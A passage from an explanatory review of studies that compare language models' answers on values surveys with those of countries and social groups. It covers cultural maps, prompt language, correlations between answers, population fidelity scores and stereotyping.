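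A model's position on the map also does not show whether its values are good or bad. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) suggests reading the map as a picture of how societies relate to one another instead of a ranking.

### Adding a model as if it were a country

To add a model, researchers ask it the ten questions and calculate its position from its answers, with the same averages and weights as for the countries. The model's answers don't affect the axes.

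Reducing ten answers to two numbers discards a lot of information. Suppose the five self-expression items have equal weight, and a model is 1.5 standard deviations above average on acceptance of homosexuality, 1.5 below on trust and average on the rest. It gets the same self-expression score as a model with five average answers. The map also hides disagreement within a country, because it uses only averages.

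Averaging also helps explain why some models land where no country does. On the trust question, national shares of trusting people range from about 5% to over 60%. A model that always answers "trust" is treated as a country where 100% of people are trusting, and one that always answers "careful" as a country where 0% are. Both fall outside the range of real countries on that item, as would any individual person from any country.

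A model that always gives extreme answers to several questions can land far outside the range of countries on the map. In Nguyen and Ahmad's test, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two other models always gave homosexuality the highest rating, 10. Many people do the same, but a country's average can reach 10 only if everyone does. A model placed "beyond Sweden" may therefore hold no view that is unusual in Sweden. Asking the model what share of people would choose each answer avoids this problem, because it can then describe a divided population.

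The prompt also makes the results harder to interpret. Nguyen and Ahmad followed an earlier study in telling the model that it is a human being, in some versions an "average" or "typical" one, so this isn't strictly default prompting. A model that followed the instruction well would land near the human average, so a position far from it may reflect an inaccurate picture of the average person as much as the model's own leanings.

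### From the first GPT models to 25 current ones

The first studies date from 2023. Nguyen and Ahmad report that "Which Humans?", by Atari and colleagues, found that models' answers to psychological measures were outliers in global data and most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In "Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models" (2023), Tao and colleagues placed five GPT models on a map of 107 countries. The models clustered near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, averaging 3.35 on the self-expression axis and 0.50 on the secular axis. The models in both studies are now out of date.

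Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao's test with twelve models, most of them small and some of them old. They included four Chinese models and AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. All ten models they could place landed on the self-expressive side, with an average position of (2.97, 0.59), very close to Tao's. Individual models differed widely on the self-expression axis, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 1.28, GPT-4o at 3.66 and GPT-4o-mini at 6.05.

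Two models have no position on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all thirty prompts, and AceGPT declined the one on national pride. Countries' positions depend heavily on these questions, so a position calculated without them, or with a middle answer filled in, would have meant little.

In July 2026, The Economist asked 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey, according to Mediafax, a Romanian news outlet. Nearly all fell in the secular, self-expressive part of the map, some further along than Sweden. The exception was Talkie, a model trained only on text published before 1931, whose answers were far more conservative but still less traditional than the prevailing values in some Latin American and African countries. Mediafax gives no coordinates, so its account supports the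 general direction but is not enough to rank the models.

### Differences between and within European countries

A map with one dot per country cannot show which people within a country a model resembles. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined this using answers to the 2023/24 round of the European Social Survey from 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They tested ten set-ups of commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Two of the set-ups use the same Mistral model with different amounts of reasoning.

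Each model answered 47 questions on values and opinions 20 times in English, and its most frequent answer became its position. The researchers dropped eight questions that some models refused. For every respondent, they then calculated

agreement = average of [1 − |a(person) − a(model)|/R],

where the a's are the two answers to a question and R is its number of options. Unlike the alignment score, this compares the model with one person at a time.

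Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least. The difference was 0.09, or about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. It was larger than the gap between any two social groups in the study. Protestants were 0.05 above Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and people who live comfortably on their income were almost 0.04 above those who find it very difficult to get by. Agreement also rose with education. Men and women differed by only 0.01.

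Some countries, such as Bulgaria, score lower than others, but differences in their populations' incomes, religions and levels of education explain little of the spread between countries. When the researchers reweighted each country's respondents to resemble the social mix of the whole sample, the spread shrank by 15% for Mistral Large and by about 8% or less for every other model.

Country of residence alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in how much individual respondents agreed with a model. Fifteen social characteristics together explained a similar amount. Country and social characteristics combined explained between 27.8% and 42.8%, so more than half of the variation was among people living in the same country with similar backgrounds. These percentages describe differences between respondents and don't measure how much of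 a model's values are national.

The result also depends on what counts as a value. On 21 questions about personal priorities, where respondents say how much they resemble a fictional person, country explained much less for most models. Broader questions, such as those on gay rights and trust in institutions, may partly measure a country's political climate.

Cautious answers can also raise agreement, because the middle of the scale is never very far from anyone's answer. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large both often chose the middle, and they had the two highest average agreement scores (0.745 and 0.708). Wightman and colleagues checked whether people's preference for middle or extreme answers could explain the group differences. They concluded that it does not explain the main pattern but may contribute to it, particularly for these two models.

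### Changing the language or naming the country

Most of these tests used English prompts, which could favour English-speaking countries. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared English with local-language prompts for ten countries. They used the World Values Survey's own translations of the questions and asked eight models for stated shares. The table gives alignment scores for two of the countries.

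| Prompt | China, all models | China, GPT-5 | Germany, all models | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English, country named | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language, country named | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

Averaged over all models, switching the language helped about as much as naming the country, and doing both helped more. But for GPT-5, the newest model in the test, naming the country accounted for nearly all of the improvement. When the prompt already named China or Germany, switching to the local language added 0.003 or nothing.

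*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) reached a similar conclusion from 332,640 answers by ten models in eleven languages. Asking models to answer from a particular country's perspective brought their answers closer to that country's survey responses than prompting them in its language did. Combining the two was no better than naming the country in English. With either method, all ten models still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. The models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on issues such as social tolerance. Japan may be on this list partly because of those neutral answers, since people in some countries also favour the middle of a scale.

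A model's own answers can resemble those of the Japanese even if it does poorly when asked to answer as they would, which is a different test. Daryani and colleagues named each of 40 countries to four models from 2026 and compared the resulting positions with the latest survey. The average error was 0.09 for Iran and 0.40 for Thailand. An error of 0.40 is as large as the average country's distance from the centre of the map. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were also among the five countries with the largest errors.

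The models' picture of countries was also somewhat out of date. For each country, the researchers identified the survey round that best matched the position a model gave when the prompt mentioned no year. The best-matching round was, on average, between 4.5 years (Gemini 3.6 Flash) and 7 years (Claude Opus 4.8) older than the latest one. Stating the year of the latest survey in the prompt made almost no difference. In the ten countries whose values had moved steadily in one direction, the models reproduced about half to two thirds of the movement.

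Models seem to match Asian public opinion less well on religion than on other topics. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared five models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Pew surveys from 12 Asian countries and territories, using questions in English and human-translated versions in local languages. The models broadly matched public opinion on general social issues but misrepresented views on religion, especially those of minorities. Prompting in local languages and adding demographic details reduced the gaps but didn't close them. The study relied on option probabilities, so part of the mismatch may come from the method. The method is less likely to explain why the models did worse on religion than on other topics, unless the religion questions had a different format.

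### Training text, human raters and company policy

The usual explanation for the liberal lean is that models learn from text by English-speaking, educated people. Talkie, a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier, gave far more conservative answers, which is good evidence that the text matters. But this evidence compares text from different periods, not different countries, and developers may also have tuned Talkie differently from a modern chatbot.

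Changing the prompt language is a cleaner comparison because the model, its raters and its maker stay the same. The local-language gains in Liu and colleagues' study must therefore come from something the model learned in that language. A study in Nature, cited by Mediafax, found that answers tend to be closer to the government's positions in countries with little press freedom. Both findings fit the training-text explanation, although developers also tune models in several languages.

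Other evidence fits it less well. The three Qwen models, which a Chinese company trained on a great deal of Chinese text, all landed on the self-expressive side of Nguyen and Ahmad's map. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, had an alignment score of 0.897 with the United States when prompted in English, but only 0.850 with China when prompted in Chinese. These models were also trained on a lot of English text, so the results rule out only the simple idea that a model takes on the values of its maker's country or main language. In the European results, people who spend the most time online agreed with the models more than average, as one would expect if they write much of the training text. Unexpectedly, so did those who spend the least.

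The evidence that human raters influence where models land comes mainly from OpinionQA's comparison of OpenAI's base and tuned models. This comparison holds the company constant, but the tuned model's answers also became less varied, which is hard to separate from its relative shift towards liberal and educated Americans. A better test, which none of the country comparisons here ran, would be to tune copies of one base model on ratings from different countries and then place each copy on the map.

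Company policy is easiest to see in the questions a model refuses to answer. According to Mediafax, some Chinese models avoid questions about Taiwan's independence or the events in Tiananmen Square, yet many give progressive answers on civil rights and same-sex marriage. It therefore seems unlikely that a policy specific to one company or government causes the shared lean. Rules that most companies share, such as avoiding hostility to minorities, could still cause it. A company's approach also doesn't determine a model's exact position, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are about three units apart on Nguyen and Ahmad's map.

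On balance, training text probably supplies much of the lean and tuning adds to it, but nobody has measured the share of each.

### What survives a change of method

Changing the tone of the prompt can move a model as far as the distance between some countries. Nguyen and Ahmad wrote neutral, friendly and combative versions of the same instructions. Mistral 7B moved by up to 2.4 units and Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.1. The models generally leaned towards self-expression already, and on average the friendly and combative versions pushed them further in that direction.

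Nguyen and Ahmad also calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

noise-to-signal = (s(repeats) + s(prompts))/s(models).

The s's are the standard deviations of one model's answers across repeated calls, its answers across different prompts, and the average answers of all the models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%), so in those cases noise exceeded the typical difference between models. This is a strong reason not to rank models by small gaps on the map, but a weaker reason to doubt the lean they share, because the denominator measures how much models differ from each other, not from countries. If every model gave almost the same liberal answer, the ratio could be high even though all of them were far from most countries.

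The nearest country changes with the survey and the method:

| Study | Human data | Model's answer | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* | Ten map items, 107 countries | Position on the map | English-speaking and Protestant European countries |
| Liu and colleagues (DeepSeek-R1) | World Values Survey, 66 countries | Stated shares | United States, then Chile |
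| *LLMs and Cultural Values* | 63 items from two value surveys | One chosen option | Netherlands, Germany, United States, Japan |
| Wightman and colleagues | European Social Survey, 30 countries | Most frequent of 20 answers | Sweden |

A country may score as similar to a model only because its answers are typical of all countries. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing each country with the average answers of all countries. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia had high alignment scores with DeepSeek-R1 but were even closer to the world average, so their scores don't indicate a special resemblance to the model. The United States was about as close to the model as to the world average. Some other rich countries were closer to the model, while most countries, including Egypt, Myanmar and Libya, were closer to the average.

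Models from different companies lean towards self-expression across languages and surveys. Their secular lean is less consistent. The Economist found it in nearly all the models it tested, but four of the ten that Nguyen and Ahmad placed were on the traditional side, including GPT-4o-mini. Daryani and colleagues found a similar split when models described named countries. Claude, GPT and Qwen made countries look more self-expressive than they are, but Gemini showed no such bias. On the traditional-secular axis, Claude, GPT and Gemini made countries look slightly too traditional, and only Qwen made them look too secular.

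## Whether answers hang together as they do in people

The two axes of the cultural map exist because answers to different questions are correlated. Countries where many people say God is important in their lives also tend to reject abortion, so one number can summarise both answers. Individuals' opinions are correlated too. For example, people who want religion to play a stronger role in society may be more likely to think mothers of young children should stay at home. Scoring each question separately does not show whether a model's answers are correlated in the same way.

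Suppose half of a country agrees with the statement about religion and half agrees with the one about mothers. In the survey, 40% of people agree with both, 40% with neither and 10% with each one alone. The correlation between the two answers is 0.6, on a scale where 1 is a perfect link, 0 is no link and −1 is a perfect link in the opposite direction. A simulator that tosses a separate coin for each answer also produces 50% agreement on each statement, so its alignment score is a perfect 1. But its answers have a correlation of zero, and only 25% of its respondents agree with both statements. A political party that used it to estimate how many voters hold both views would underestimate the share by 15 percentage points.

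Some ways of questioning a model cannot show such links between answers. Stated shares describe one question at a time and include no individual respondents. Under default prompting, answers from separate calls are independent, so their correlation is zero apart from chance. Links can appear only if a model answers many questions in one conversation, or if the prompts describe different people or groups.

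### Early criteria for simulated samples

Argyle and colleagues, who introduced silicon sampling, wanted more than matching percentages and set four criteria for what they called *algorithmic fidelity*. Readers should be unable to tell simulated answers from human ones, and should be able to infer a respondent's background from the simulated answers. The answers should follow naturally from the description in the prompt. Opinions, demographic traits and behaviour should also relate to each other as they do in comparable human data, which Argyle and colleagues called *pattern correspondence*.

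Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions*, tested pattern correspondence with models that are now old. They described members of a German election panel by age, gender, education, vocational qualification, region and party, and had the models name the country's most important problem. For each trait they calculated *Cramér's V*, which measures how strongly the trait and the answer go together, from 0 to 1:

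V = √(χ²/(N · min(r − 1, c − 1))),

where N is the number of respondents, r and c are the numbers of rows and columns in the table of traits and answers, and χ² measures how far that table departs from one with no link. For Llama 2, the values were usually within 0.05 of those in the survey. The main exception was region, which mattered too much in the model's answers.

Cramér's V measures only how strong a link is, so a model can do well on this measure and still be seriously wrong about which groups hold which views. If a model had Green voters worry about immigration and voters of the right-wing AfD worry about the climate, V could be just as high as if the answers were the right way round.

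The best-known reply to Argyle and colleagues came from Bisbee and colleagues in 2024. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average simulated answers in Bisbee's study were close to the survey's, but the simulations lacked much of the variation in people's opinions and did not reproduce how those opinions relate to demographic traits. The two failures are connected, because an answer that never varies cannot correlate with anything.

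### Correlations between questions

Libovický had his four models fill in whole questionnaires. Each model answered all 143 questions in a single conversation, and he treated every conversation as one respondent. He then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, once across a model's conversations and once across the people surveyed in each of six countries. His *self-correlation distance* compares the two sets of correlations:

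D = √(Σ (c(i, j) − h(i, j))²),

where c(i, j) is the correlation between questions i and j in the model's answers, h(i, j) is the same correlation in people's answers, and the sum runs over all pairs. Leaving out h gives the overall strength of the model's correlations. The published values are much smaller than these formulas would give for 143 questions, so he must have rescaled them, and they are useful only for comparison with one another.

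The table shows the results for sampled answers to English prompts, with three countries for comparison.

| Answers from | Squared difference from American averages | Strength of correlations | Self-correlation distance from the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, reasoning first | 0.022 | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Mistral, direct | 0.041 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| Llama 3, reasoning first | 0.059 | 1.70 | 1.29 |
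| Llama 3, direct | 0.073 | 0.90 | 1.26 |
| Qwen 2.5, reasoning first | 0.062 | 1.52 | 1.25 |
| Qwen 2.5, direct | 0.074 | 3.33 | 2.13 |
| EuroLLM, reasoning first | 0.125 | 2.97 | 1.74 |
| EuroLLM, direct | 0.059 | 2.55 | 1.56 |
| People in the United States | – | 1.66 | – |
| People in Britain | 0.009 | 1.54 | 0.79 |
| People in Iran | 0.046 | 1.06 | 0.95 |

With written reasoning, Mistral's average answers were about as close to the American ones as those of other Western countries are (0.009 to 0.024 between any two of the four Western countries in the study). But its self-correlation distance from the United States was 1.62, while no two human populations were more than 0.95 apart. Its answers correlated with one another much too strongly. Libovický describes such answers as rigid and overly simple, since people often hold opinions that do not seem to belong together.

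He calls this a paradox, because the set-up with the best averages had one of the worse correlation patterns. Across all languages, countries and set-ups, smaller errors in the averages went with larger self-correlation distances for Mistral (a correlation of −0.66) and Llama 3 (−0.37), but the two kinds of error tended to rise and fall together for EuroLLM (0.28) and Qwen (0.12). A good match on averages is therefore a poor guide to the correlations for all of these models.

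One weakness of the new measure is that it mixes the strength of correlations with their pattern, so two populations can't be far apart if the correlations between answers are weak in both. Germany, Iran and China have the weakest correlations of the six countries and are also the closest to each other (0.64 to 0.69), although their average answers differ a great deal. Llama 3's correlations were also weak when it answered directly, which probably helps explain why its distance from China was only 0.93.

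Chance also affects the correlations more for models than for countries. Two unrelated questions typically show a correlation of about 0.1 across 100 conversations but only about 0.02 across the 2,596 Americans in the survey. Libovický gives no noise ceiling for the distance, so some of the gap between models and people may come from the smaller number of conversations. Asking every question in one conversation may also contribute to the gap, because a model may repeat numbers from its earlier answers.

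Greedy decoding rules out this kind of test because it produces only one completed questionnaire, and correlations can't be calculated from one. With English prompts, it also put all four models' averages further from the American averages than sampling did, with or without reasoning. The difference was large for EuroLLM's direct answers (0.165 with greedy decoding, 0.059 with sampling) and small for Qwen's (0.082 and 0.074). Libovický found that the averages settled after about 100 conversations and that Kullback-Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Most earlier studies used between one and ten.

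### Correlations across groups

Many studies ask each question in a separate call, so they have no simulated individuals whose answers they could correlate. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) instead correlates the average answers of ten groups, including women, Germans and conservatives, to 175 World Values Survey questions. If the groups that put more weight on family also put more weight on respect for authority, the answers to those two questions correlate across the groups.

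The researchers compared two ways of making a small model, Phi-3-mini, answer as members of a group would. One was group prompting, and the other was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, one for each group. Its developers made these versions by *fine-tuning*, or training an existing model further on chosen texts. The texts came from Reddit forums where members of a group answer questions, such as AskAGerman. Each set-up answered every question 500 times.

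For eight of the ten groups, OpinionGPT's answer distributions on single questions were closer to people's than those from group prompting. Group prompting narrowed the spread of answers, while OpinionGPT widened it, often beyond the human level.

The correlations gave a different result. The table shows two measures, each given first for individual questions and then for 12 broad topics. The pattern score is high if the same pairs of questions are correlated in the model's answers as in people's. The error is the typical difference in size between a model's correlation and the human one.

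| Compared with people's correlations | Pattern, questions | Error, questions | Pattern, topics | Error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Survey averages shuffled between groups | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

Group prompting reproduced the pattern slightly better than OpinionGPT, but OpinionGPT had the smaller error on individual questions. Group prompting did better on both measures only for broad topics. Neither method reproduced the pattern much better than shuffled averages did. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT's separate versions may have diverged during training, whereas group prompting uses the same model for every group.

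Results from one small model are weak evidence for preferring either method, and ten groups are few for calculating correlations. The score of 0.999 between the two halves of the survey shows that the survey had enough respondents, but not that a different choice of groups would produce the same correlations. Correlations across group averages can also differ from those across individuals, even in direction, so these results don't show whether a simulated German's opinions fit together like a real German's.

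### Machine bias

A model can also misrepresent how groups differ on a single question. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, examined this using World Values Survey respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States, interviewed between 1995 and 2018. They divided the respondents by country, survey round, sex, age, education, employment and marital status into 687 groups of at least 20 people. Each prompt imitated an interview in which the respondent had already given these details, and ended with a question about happiness, left-right political position, religious attendance or trust. The models, which included GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, are now out of date.

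The models made the groups far too similar. For Mixtral on happiness, the median scaled Wasserstein distance between two groups was 0.033, compared with 0.115 in the survey. How well a model matched a group therefore depended mostly on how close that group was to the model's average answer. This closeness mattered more than the groups' demographic traits in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question, and in some cases it accounted for about 95% of the variation in the errors.

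A model that answers "quite happy" for nearly everyone will seem to represent contented groups well, but its usual answer on religious attendance may suit completely different people. Boelaert and colleagues call this pattern *machine bias*. The model's answers on each topic are strongly biased and vary little, and the direction of the bias changes at random from one topic to the next. They contrast it with social bias, in which a model consistently favours certain groups.

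Their results are good evidence that a model can appear to favour a group by accident. But four questions are too few to show that the direction of the bias is generally random, and the models' shared lean towards self-expression values appears in studies with many more questions. Both kinds of bias may well exist.

### Three components of fidelity

A model can misrepresent groups by making their answers too similar, or by producing large enough differences but assigning them to the wrong groups. To separate these errors, da Silva and colleagues calculate three components for each question. Let s(i) be the survey's answer distribution for group i, m(i) the model's distribution for the same group, and d the scaled Wasserstein distance.

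*Accuracy* measures how close the model is to each of the n groups:

accuracy = 1 − (1/n) · Σ d(s(i), m(i)).

This is the alignment score averaged over groups instead of questions.

*Adaptability* compares the model's between-group variation with the survey's. It uses the median distance over all pairs of groups:

A = median d(m(i), m(j)) / median d(s(i), s(j)), adaptability = min(A, 1/A).

A model with half the survey's variation and one with twice as much both score 0.5.

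*Structure* measures whether the same pairs of groups are alike. The researchers rank all pairs by their distance in the survey and again by their distance in the model's answers, and then calculate the correlation ρ between the two rankings:

structure = max(0, ρ).

The overall *Population Fidelity Score* is the cube root of the product of its three components, so it is zero if any component is zero.

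The paper illustrates this with three equally large groups, A, B and C, whose average positions on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. One model gives every group the distribution of the whole population, a second exaggerates the differences between the groups, and a third swaps groups B and C.

| | Distance A–B | Distance A–C | Distance B–C | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
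| Survey | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| Same answers for all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differences exaggerated | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.82 |
| B and C swapped | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

All three models reproduce the whole population's answers exactly and have the same accuracy, so only the other two components show what went wrong.

However, the structure score shows only which groups resemble each other, not which side each group is on. Suppose a fourth model swapped groups A and C, the two extremes. The distances between the groups would stay the same, so adaptability and structure would both be a perfect 1. Accuracy would fall only to 0.87, and the overall score would be 0.95. A model that attributed conservatives' opinions to liberals and liberals' to conservatives could therefore score higher than one that merely exaggerated the gap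 between them.

### High accuracy, little structure

The team tested six open models with about 2 to 31 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, using the same groups and questions as Boelaert and colleagues did. Including fine-tuned versions of the open models, two sets of Mixtral answers and two methods of questioning, there were 164 runs. Median accuracy was 0.83, median adaptability 0.50 and median structure 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three components in 159 of the runs.

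Even the model's accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A baseline that predicts the average of all groups for every group had an accuracy between 0.85 and 0.92, depending on the question. It matched or beat the model in 157 of the 164 runs, and the model was ahead by at most 0.036 in the other seven. The model's median skill relative to this baseline was −0.56, where 0 would mean the two were equally good. However, the baseline, like the demographic lookup table, needs real answers to the question being tested.

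Adding more variation rarely helped. Of the 52 runs with current models that the team had not fine-tuned, 43 made the groups too similar and nine made them too different. All nine were on religious attendance or trust, and the correlation behind the structure score exceeded 0.1 in only one of them.

The median hides large differences between models and questions. These are overall scores for sampled answers, without any extra fine-tuning:

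| Model | Happiness | Political position | Religious attendance | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | 0.245 | 0.317 | 0 | 0.221 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.488 | 0.285 | 0 | 0.233 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.072 | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.300 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.352 | 0.380 | 0.593 | 0.363 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.373 | 0.270 | 0.726 | 0.416 |

Newer models have made progress on this problem, but unevenly. On religious attendance, GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.726 implies a structure score of at least 0.45, far above the median of 0.06. It recovered a good part of the real pattern, while GPT-3 recovered none. On political position, though, Terra scored lower than GPT-3, and the smallest model in the test scored best on happiness.

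Sampling noise in the survey probably makes all the structure scores too low. The groups average 39 respondents, and two groups of that size with identical opinions would differ by about 9 percentage points on the trust question by chance. The noise ceiling for structure is therefore below 1, but the paper does not estimate it. A median of 0.06 is still very low, but it doesn't mean that the models captured only 6% of what was possible.

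da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that four questions and five countries are a narrow basis, and that they used English prompts even for Mexico and Russia. The method of questioning also affected the results, adaptability most of all. When the team reran Mixtral with different software and a compressed copy of the model, its average error on sampled trust answers changed by 0.135. Small differences between models from separate studies may therefore come from how the researchers ran them. Within the study, the main result was stable. Structure remained the weakest component in at least 156 runs under every alternative formula the team tried.

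### Training a model on a country's answers

If group prompting does not produce realistic differences, developers could train a model on survey answers instead. The same study tested a method called CultureLLM on the six open models. The method takes 50 World Values Survey questions, adds paraphrases, and trains each model to give one target answer per question, derived from a country's overall results. The researchers made a German and a Mexican version of each model. None of the four test questions was in the training data.

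The Mexican versions moved 0.038 closer to the average Mexican answers on a scale from 0 to 1, so their training would look successful if judged only by national averages. But their overall fidelity score for groups within Mexico fell by 0.010 on average and rose in only 18 of 48 comparisons. The German versions moved 0.084 further from the average German answers, and their fidelity score within Germany fell by 0.021.

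Differences between groups shrank in both countries. Median adaptability fell from 0.75 to 0.50 within Germany and from 0.62 to 0.42 within Mexico, while structure hardly changed. This is unsurprising, because a model trained on a single correct German answer to each question is unlikely to answer differently for a retired widow in Germany than for a student.

Training on whole answer distributions might avoid this, and the researchers tried two such methods on the smallest model, Qwen3-VL 2B. Training on the answer distributions of 46 countries raised the median fidelity score from 0.26 to 0.33, but the model had already seen some of the answers, because the training data included the happiness and trust questions for four of the five test countries. Training on the distributions of 22 social groups in the United States should have been the best preparation for reproducing group differences,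 but the median score fell to 0.17. Most of the test groups were not American, so this result may only show that training on American groups does not transfer to other countries.

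## When a model gives the stereotype instead of the typical answer

A model trained to give one German answer to each question makes Germans seem more alike than they are. Group prompting can also cause the opposite error, in which a model picks an answer that sets a group apart and presents it as the answer most members would give. Researchers often call both errors stereotyping, but they have different causes and need different tests.

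### Average, typical, collapsed and stereotyped answers

Suppose a survey asks how often people attend religious services. In one group, 45% answer "never", 35% "sometimes" and 20% "weekly". Among everyone else, the shares are 60%, 35% and 5%.

If the options are numbered 1 to 3, the group's *average answer* is 1.75, which nobody gave. Its *typical answer*, the one members give most often, is "never". A model whose answers have *collapsed* onto the typical answer says "never" every time and leaves out the 55% of the group who answer differently. The *stereotype* is "weekly", because weekly attendance distinguishes the group from everyone else, even though only one member in five attends weekly.

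Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, an economics paper based on psychological research, measure how distinctive an answer t is with a likelihood ratio:

R(t) = P(t | group)/P(t | comparison group).

The ratio is 0.75 for "never" (45/60), 1 for "sometimes" and 4 for "weekly". In their model, people who think about a group recall its most distinctive members first and give them too much weight. One version of the formula is

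P*(t) = P(t | group) · R(t)^θ / Σ P(s | group) · R(s)^θ,

where P* is the distorted share, θ is the strength of the distortion and the sum runs over all answers s. At θ = 0 the beliefs are accurate. At θ = 1 the share of weekly attenders rises from 20% to 54%, so the stereotype becomes the majority answer. The same formula lowers the share of weekly attenders among everyone else from 5% to 1%. The real gap between the two averages is 0.30, and the distorted one is 0.99.

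The table compares five ways of answering for the group:

| Answers given for the group | Never | Sometimes | Weekly | Average | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 45% | 35% | 20% | 1.75 | 1 |
| Everyone else's answers | 60% | 35% | 5% | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| Partly stereotyped (θ = 1) | 22.7% | 23.5% | 53.8% | 2.31 | 0.72 |
| Always the option nearest the average | 0% | 100% | 0% | 2 | 0.68 |
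| Always the typical answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0.63 |
| Always the stereotype | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3 | 0.38 |

The partly stereotyped answers score better than the typical answer given every time, even though they make an answer chosen by a fifth of the group look like the majority's. A researcher therefore can't tell from a low alignment score whether a model has stereotyped a group or just repeated the group's typical answer. To find out, the researcher has to check whether the options the model chose too often are the group's common answers or its distinctive ones.

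### Why similar groups are easy to stereotype

Stereotypes are most misleading when two groups are alike. Americans over 65 are more common in Florida than elsewhere, so "elderly" is the most distinctive age for a Floridian, but only about 17% of Floridians are that old. Bordalo and colleagues prove that if the answers, ordered from most to least common, have the same order in both groups, the most distinctive answer is not the typical one for at least one group. In the attendance example, "never" is the most common answer and "weekly" the least common in both populations. If the order in one group is the reverse of the other, the stereotype is also the typical answer, so a model that gives it gets the majority right.

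A stereotype also depends on the comparison group. To test this, the researchers briefly showed 301 people pictures of 25 girls, 13 in purple T-shirts and 12 in green, next to 25 boys. For some participants, the boys wore the same colours as the girls. For others, the boys wore blue instead of green, so only girls wore green and only boys wore blue. The share of participants who mistook a group's less common colour for its most common one was 35% in the first condition and 46% in the second, though the girls' shirts were the same in both.

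Most group prompts name no comparison group. A prompt to answer as a Catholic could imply a contrast with Protestants or with people of no religion, and the distinctive answers depend on which is meant. A researcher who calls a model's answer a stereotype therefore has to state the comparison and have enough respondents to estimate the ratio precisely. If the 20% of weekly attenders came from a sample of 50 people, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9% to 31%. Even if the 5% for everyone else were exact, the ratio could be from about 1.8 to 6.2.

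### Naming a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) described an early case of this problem in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, built a test set, GlobalOpinionQA, from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. They took the probabilities that one of the company's models, now long out of date, assigned to the answer options and compared them with each country's answers, measuring similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance.

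With default prompting, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt also asked "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", naming one of six countries, the model's answers moved towards those of the named country. For China and Russia, they became more similar to that country's answers than to any other's.

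The improvement in the average hid some bad errors. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. When asked to answer as someone from Russia, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. Among Russians, about 31% chose "unacceptable" and 42.1% chose "acceptable", so the model had almost ruled out the most common answer. Its written explanation referred to traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

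About 31% of Americans also chose "unacceptable", so the likelihood ratio between the two countries is close to 1. They hardly differ on this option, so the model didn't exaggerate a real difference between them.

A model can also choose the right majority answer but explain it with generalisations. When the question named Turkey, the model answered that the government should be able to stop people from publicly calling for violent protests, and cited Turkish deference to authority. In the survey, 57% of Turks chose that option. When the researchers asked the same question in Turkish without naming the country, the model chose free speech.

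Durmus and colleagues give examples like these but don't count how often the problem occurs. They suggest that the model had seen little text about some countries and had learned only superficial associations.

### Text about a group and text by its members

Another explanation is that models may learn about a group from text written by outsiders. People rarely state their race, age or disability when they write online, so a phrase such as "a blind person" may just as well come from someone writing about blind people as from a blind author. A model prompted with that label might then answer as outsiders imagine the group would.

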